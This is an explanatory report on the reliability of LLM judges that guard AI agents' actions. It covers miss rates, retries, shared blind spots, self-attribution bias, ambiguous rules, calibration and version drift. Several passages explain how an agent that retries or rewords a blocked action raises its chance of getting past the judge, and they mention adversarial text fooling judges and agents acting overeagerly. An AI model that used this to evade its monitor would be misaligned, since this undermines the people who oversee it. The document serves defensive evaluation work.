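Rhodes tested COVER on the credit agent's 73 conditions using 36 synthetic records of the agent's actions. According to the rule set's own grading, 49 of the 73 conditions were checkable.

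| Method | Conditions given to code | Rightly | Wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four models agree | 41 | 34 | 7 |
| COVER | 20 | 17 | 3 |

COVER rejected five of the seven conditions that the models had unanimously got wrong, which left two errors. A third error presumably came from a condition the models had not nominated, because the procedure also tries other conditions if the budget allows. But COVER found only 35% of the checkable conditions, compared with 69% for unanimous agreement, so a judge would have to handle many conditions that code could have settled.

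The tests may select conditions little better than chance. Picking 20 of the 41 nominated conditions at random would have dropped three or four of the seven errors on average, compared with COVER's five. The share of correct choices rose only from 83% to 85%. Rhodes wanted COVER to beat unanimous agreement while giving up less coverage, and he reports that it didn't meet that goal.

His first version failed. It admitted a check if its verdicts matched those of a reference judge, another language model. Of 173 conditions from the EU AI Act, 43 passed. For 16 of these, the reference judge had given the same verdict in every case, so matching it was easy. Of the other 27, 67% were truly checkable, hardly more than the 62% in the pool they came from. A check that reproduces a judge's verdicts also reproduces its mistakes, which may include treating a question of judgement as mechanical.

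This is a reason for caution about *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which turns users' corrections into lasting rules for a coding agent. TellOnce gives each rule a check in code, a check by a judge, or no check. It tests each check on generated examples that have expected answers. It activates the check only if a separate model call, which doesn't see those answers, labels the examples the same way and the check then gets every example right. This should catch plain coding errors, but two models could easily share a wrong idea of what the user meant. When no reliable check exists, TellOnce can keep the rule as guidance for the agent, which is better than recording a meaningless pass.

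### Keeping a person in the sorting

Rhodes argues that firms need an automatic procedure because agents meet too many rules for people to sort. US federal regulations contain over a million binding restrictions, and thousands may apply to a single firm. But he also says that whether a condition is checkable depends on the condition, not the action. If so, a firm can sort each condition once and revisit it only when the rule changes. Hong and colleagues sorted their 126 requirements by hand.

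A firm with thousands of rules could save effort by having people review only the conditions that models assign to code, because a wrong label there goes unnoticed. With unanimous agreement as the first filter, reviewers would have read 33 of Rhodes's 231 regulatory conditions and 41 of the credit agent's 73. They would also need to see the generated check, because a check can pass all of COVER's tests and still cover only part of its rule. One of the credit agent's rules, for example, had three separate requirements, and the generated check tested only one of them.

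## How far a judge's verdict can be relied on

An owner can't tell from a judge's error rates alone whether a particular block is likely to be right, or how much a month of mistakes could cost. In March, Anthropic reported a miss rate of 17% and a false-positive rate of 0.4% for auto mode. These rates came from two different sets of coding actions and may not hold for other work, so any calculation from them is only an illustration.

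### When dangerous actions are rare

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. On average, the judge catches 8.3 of the dangerous actions and misses 1.7. It also blocks 0.4% of the 9,990 harmless actions, or about 40. So only about eight of its roughly 48 blocks, or one in six, are correct.

Most blocks were right in the earlier example, where 20 of 1,000 actions were dangerous. The error rates here are the same, and only the share of dangerous actions has changed. When fewer than about one action in 200 is dangerous, most blocks are false alarms.

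The judge is still useful when one in 1,000 actions is dangerous, because only about one in 5,900 of the actions it allows is dangerous. But an owner who assumes the agent misbehaved whenever the judge blocks an action will usually be wrong.

### When the agent tries again

If a judge blocks a dangerous action 83% of the time and the agent tries three times, the chance that at least one attempt passes depends on how strongly the judge's errors are correlated. If the errors are independent, the judge blocks all three attempts with probability 0.83³, or about 57%, so the chance is about 43%. If they are fully correlated, the judge gives the same verdict every time and the chance stays at 17%.

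Most judges probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose a judge always blocks 66% of dangerous actions and blocks the other 34% at random, half the time. Its average miss rate is still 17%, but the chance that at least one of three attempts at the same dangerous action passes is 0.34 × (1 − 0.5³), or about 30%. Cursor's unstable verdicts suggest such a mixture. An agent that rewords its request after each refusal also makes the errors less correlated, because the judge then sees a partly new case.

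When a judge's errors are correlated, retrying a blocked action is less likely to work, but the judge also misses the same actions every time. Limiting the number of attempts therefore doesn't stop an action in the 17% that the judge misses. Adversarial text can also mislead a judge, and the miss rate on ordinary cases doesn't predict how often that will happen.

### What a judge adds to a spending cap

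The office in the earlier example has a cap of $2,000 a month. Suppose the agent attempts ten letter-only violations in a month, each of which would waste $500, and buys nothing else.

| Guard | Expected loss | Worst possible month |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Judge alone | $850 | $5,000 |
| Cap alone | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Cap and judge | At most $850 | $2,000 |

The last row follows from a general bound:

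expected loss ≤ min(cap, attempts × miss rate × size)

The average monthly loss can't exceed the cap, because no single month's loss can. It also can't exceed $850 (10 × 0.17 × $500), the average loss with the judge alone, because adding a cap never increases a loss. The average loss is therefore at most the smaller of the cap and $850, whether or not the judge's errors are correlated.

Correlation between the judge's errors affects how often the worst month happens. If the errors are independent, the judge misses at least four of the ten purchases in about 7% of months, and the office loses the full $2,000. If all ten purchases use the same trick and the judge either allows them all or blocks them all, the office loses $2,000 in 17% of months and nothing in the rest. The average loss falls to $340, but the worst month is more than twice as common. Without the cap, the office would lose $5,000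 whenever the judge allowed all ten. Only the cap limits the loss in the worst month, since even a very accurate judge could miss all ten purchases.

The judge lowers the bound only if its miss rate is below 40%, the point at which ten attempts would cost $2,000 on average. The judge in AmPermBench missed 70% of the unauthorised actions it read. Retries can also push the miss rate above 40%. Three independent attempts at each purchase raise it from 17% to 43%, and raise the second part of the bound to about $2,140. The bound is then the $2,000 cap, although the average loss would be a little lower, at about $1,760.

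### Whether the judge shares the agent's blind spots

A judge is most useful when it notices what the agent overlooked. If an agent and a judge each miss 10% of dangerous actions, and their errors are independent, only 1% get past both. If they miss the same 10%, the judge catches none of the dangerous actions that the agent missed.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much more often two models make the same mistakes than would be expected by chance, given their accuracies. They gave 39 models 8,707 hard questions, once as multiple choice and once with free-text answers. Nine judge models then marked the free-text answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were more like their own (average correlation 0.84).

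Judge models tend to give higher scores to models that resemble them. Part of this is legitimate, because accurate models tend to resemble a good judge. But when Goel and colleagues held accuracy constant, the correlation between similarity and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, a large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51%, against 41% for the small Qwen model). In a separate comparison of 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

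*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

Choosing a judge from a different company than the agent's removes only a little of the overlap in their mistakes. In the set of 71 models, coming from the same company raised agreement on wrong answers by only about two percentage points. Accuracy had a much larger effect, with agreement rising by more than 13 points when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. A stronger judge may therefore share more of a strong agent's mistakes.

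These were exam questions, and the models are now old. A guard usually has to decide whether the user wanted something, and wrong answers about chemistry are weak evidence of how models would judge that. More recent evidence suggests that different judge models make mostly different errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 when they checked agents' work against written criteria. On average, their errors overlapped by only 20.6% for coding and 16.1% for research. GPT-5.4 judged coding work strictly, often treating optional conditions as requirements.

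That overlap is low, but it doesn't show that the errors are independent. If it means the percentage of errors made by either judge that were made by both, two judges that each err independently on 20% of cases would overlap by only 11%. The comparison is also between judges, so it doesn't show whether a judge overlooks the same things as the agent it checks.

Public code reviews offer evidence on agents and judges together, but it is hard to interpret. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, collected 248,641 sets of code changes that AI products wrote and reviewed. In 208,145 of them, a product reviewed its own work. Three of the four products that both wrote and reviewed enough code left 58% to 65% more comments on their own changes than on other products' changes, though one might expect fewer if products went easy on themselves. GitHub's Copilot,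 for instance, averaged 2.35 comments on its own changes and 1.49 on others'. The fourth product, Codex, averaged about 0.9 on both.

Most of the difference came from a small number of changes with many comments, and the two groups may differ in size, language and difficulty. A comment can also be wrong, and two products may run the same model. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb say they can't use their data to test for shared blind spots, because it doesn't include which model was used or which defects were really there. They propose planting known defects and comparing reviewers that use the same model, a related model and an unrelated one.

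How the developer presents an action to the judge may matter more than which company made the judge. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models and found that they often rated an action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own earlier turn in a conversation than when a user presented the same action in a new conversation. Just telling a model that it had written the action had little effect.

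In one test, models rated code patches they had written. When a model did this in a new conversation, it rated a random working patch above a random faulty one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when it rated the patch in a later turn of the same conversation, and to 89% when it did so in the same reply. Asking the agent itself "is this safe?" before each action saves money, but is therefore likely to be a worse check than sending the action to a fresh copy of the same model. Auto mode and Codex both use a separate judge.

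Shared blind spots matter less if the developer measured the judge's miss rate on the agent's own mistakes, because that rate already includes the misses they cause. Anthropic's 17% probably includes them, since both the overeager agents and the judge were Claude models. A rate measured on synthetic cases or another model's actions could be too low. Khullar and colleagues also found that the bias was strongest for actions the model had just generated and weak or absent for actions from elsewhere, so a fixed set of test cases may not reveal it.

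### One rule, several readings

A judge can also make a mistake because the rule has more than one reasonable reading. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), He, Nadeem and colleagues asked five open models whether chatbot replies complied with 56 written rules, adapted from rules Anthropic had published for Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two, including "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", there was disagreement in more than 85%.

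These figures overstate how often any two judges disagree. If each of five judges independently departs from the usual answer in 13% of cases, the panel is unanimous only about half the time. The rules are also much vaguer than most company policies, and they govern what a chatbot writes, so judges should disagree less over a refund policy.

The reason for the disagreement does apply to live actions. He and colleagues told each model to read the rules narrowly, sticking to the text, or broadly, following their purpose. They then looked at the cases where the two readings gave opposite verdicts. Without either instruction, all five models leaned towards the broad reading on average, but to different degrees, and most leaned towards the narrow reading on some rules. The office owner's ban on "lasting commitments" has the same ambiguity. A judge that reads it narrowly might allow a subscription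 that she can cancel at any time, while one that reads it broadly might block it because it renews.

Telling the judges how to read a rule usually reduced disagreement, and so did rewording it. He and colleagues changed a rule that replies must "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery to say that they must not "promote or condone" them. Disagreement, measured on one model given 12 different reading instructions, fell from 0.265 to 0.027. However, a reply that never mentions torture satisfies the new version and arguably breaks the original. Most of the human reviewers saw no substantial change of meaning, but He and colleagues warn that a rule that is read more consistently isn't necessarily closer to what its writer intended.

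Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, ran a test closer to what a guard does. Their judges read records of agents' actions and a safety policy, and labelled each record safe or unsafe. The researchers then reworded the policy without changing its meaning, which three people confirmed, and counted how many verdicts changed. To allow for random variation, they subtracted the share that changed when the judge received an identical prompt again:

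excess flip rate = flips after rewording − flips on an identical rerun

This reached 9.1% among four small models of the kind developers use for fast checks. For three of the four, the most disruptive change was moving an exception from its rule to a section at the front. Auto mode's policy also combines block rules with exceptions, so where the exceptions are placed could matter there too.

The judges did respond to substantive changes. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, 32% to 71% of verdicts flipped, almost all from unsafe to safe. But harmless rewording also flipped verdicts, and 18% to 43% of those flips were on cases that human raters had considered clear. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger model, had no excess flips, although 31% of its flips were on clear cases.

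These rates probably overstate the problem for live actions. Half of the cases drawn from the main dataset were deliberately ambiguous, compared with about 10% of the full dataset, and the judges read finished records. Still, a deployer can easily run the same check by rewording or reordering a policy and comparing the verdicts. *LPG* (2026) reports that changing only the order of the rules moved the accuracy of some fast guard models by up to 7.4 percentage points.

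For some policies, better wording or a better model can reduce errors but never remove them all. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) argues that whether a perfect guard can exist depends on the policy, and that a guard that is a language model faces the same limit. A monitor that sees every action can exactly enforce a policy that names a definite set of harmful actions. A policy such as "no lasting commitments" doesn't name such a set until someone decides what counts as a lasting commitment.

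### Whether stated confidence can be trusted

A guard could allow or block the cases its judge is sure about and escalate the rest. This works only if the judge is *calibrated*, meaning that verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Researchers usually measure this by grouping verdicts by confidence and averaging the gaps:

calibration error = Σ (*n*ᵢ/*N*) × |*c*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ|

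Here *n*ᵢ is the number of verdicts in group *i*, *N* is the total number, *c*ᵢ is the group's average confidence and *a*ᵢ is the share of its verdicts that were right.

Judges are often overconfident. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found a calibration error of 39 to 47 percentage points for GPT-4o, depending on how the researchers obtained its confidence. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) asked a judge for the probability that one answer was better than the other in each of 490 pairs. When the judge gave a probability of 80% or more, its stated probabilities averaged 88%, but it was right only 76% of the time. An owner who accepted those verdicts without review would therefore get twice as many wrong ones as the judge's probabilities implied.

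A judge's stated probability can also be too low. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) tested a judge that estimates how likely it is that the evidence supports a claim. The evidence supported 29% of the claims that the judge rated at about 5%. A threshold such as JevAct's 5% can therefore work with one model but not another.

Developers can correct much of a judge's overconfidence with labelled examples. In *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a judge's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 23.5 to 40.1 points, depending on the benchmark. Rescaling all its scores by one number reduced the calibration error to between 3.2 and 6.2 points without changing any verdicts. But *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) points out that earlier studies of judges' confidence hadn't tested whether a correction fitted on one task works on another. Buying a better model may not solve the problem either.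 In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tested 15 models on 200 questions, the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and newer models weren't always better.

These studies covered text and exam questions. Live actions add another difficulty because dangerous ones are so rare. Suppose a judge is well calibrated on a test set where half the actions are dangerous. When it assigns a 90% probability of danger, the odds are nine to one. If one live action in 1,000 is dangerous, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%. A deployer therefore needs to calibrate the judge on a realistic mix of actions, or adjust for the difference, before using a confidence threshold.

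### Measuring misses on real cases

Before relying on a judge, deployers should measure its misses on the actions their own agent proposes. Published error rates are a poor substitute. For example, *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that judges misclassified between 9% and 24% of phone agents' completed tasks, depending on the judge.

Misses are hard to find among the allowed actions. In the example with 10,000 actions, a random sample of 500 allowed ones would contain a miss less than 10% of the time. It is more efficient to review the riskiest kinds of allowed action, such as deletions and payments, and to collect incidents, near misses and actions that people refused. The deployer can also plant cases, but should report them separately because they may be easier to spot.

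It also takes many test cases to establish a low miss rate. A judge that misses 1% of dangerous actions has a 5% chance of catching all 300 in a test of 300. So a deployer who wants to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1% needs about 300 dangerous cases with no misses. The test should cover the whole guard as well as the judge, including any clauses wrongly left for code to check.

### Repeating the same case

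The deployer should also run each case several times, with the settings the live judge will use. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), three judges, including GPT-5.4, labeled each agent action as safe or unsafe three times, with randomness set to the minimum. Each judge's verdict changed on one to five of 84 cases. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which used a more random setting, repeat verdicts from the same judge agreed 86% of the time, and verdicts from different judges agreed 76% of the time.

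Consistency alone isn't a reason to trust a judge. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) had judges choose the better of two answers. On one benchmark, the small model Qwen 3 8B was about as consistent across reruns as Claude Opus 4.6. But swapping the order of the answers changed Qwen's verdict on 37% of the pairs and Opus's on 2%. Qwen was often consistent because it chose an answer by its position. The equivalent test for a guard is to change something irrelevant, such as the order of the rules, in addition to rerunning it on the same input.

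### Testing again after an update

A new version of a judge can behave quite differently under the same instructions. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) describes a system that used a judge to select the best 30% of proposals. After the judge changed from Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2, 59% of the selection was different, and the new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. The system kept producing scores, so an operator could easily have missed the problem.

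Updating a judge model doesn't reliably improve it. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared judges' essay scores with human scores across five model updates. Agreement clearly changed in four of them, but not always in the same direction. It rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell by more from 4.5 to 4.6. Grading essays is a different task from blocking actions, so the size of these changes may not be the same for judges that block actions.

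A deployer can detect such changes by keeping a fixed set of cases that people have labelled and rerunning the judge on them after every update. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends doing so after changes to the prompt as well as the model. If the judge starts blocking more live actions, either the judge or the agent may have changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) explains that the fixed cases can show which one changed, because a change in the agent can't affect the judge's results on them.

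*RADE* (2026) suggests measuring drift as the share of requests whose outcome differs between two versions:

*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

Here *g*ₜ(*x*) is the outcome that version *t* gives for request *x*. The deployer should calculate *D* separately for dangerous and harmless cases. Suppose a test set has 900 harmless actions and 100 dangerous ones, and the old judge misses 10 of the dangerous ones. If the new judge misses the same 10 plus 10 more, and nothing else changes, *D* for the whole set is only 1%, even though the miss rate has doubled from 10% to 20%.

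Updating the agent is also a reason to retest the judge, because the new agent may make mistakes that the old test cases don't include. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that judges retrained on newer models' answers were much better at evaluating those answers than judges trained on older models' answers. *RADE* therefore recommends testing on fresh cases alongside the fixed set. For a guard, the fresh cases should include recent actions from the new agent.
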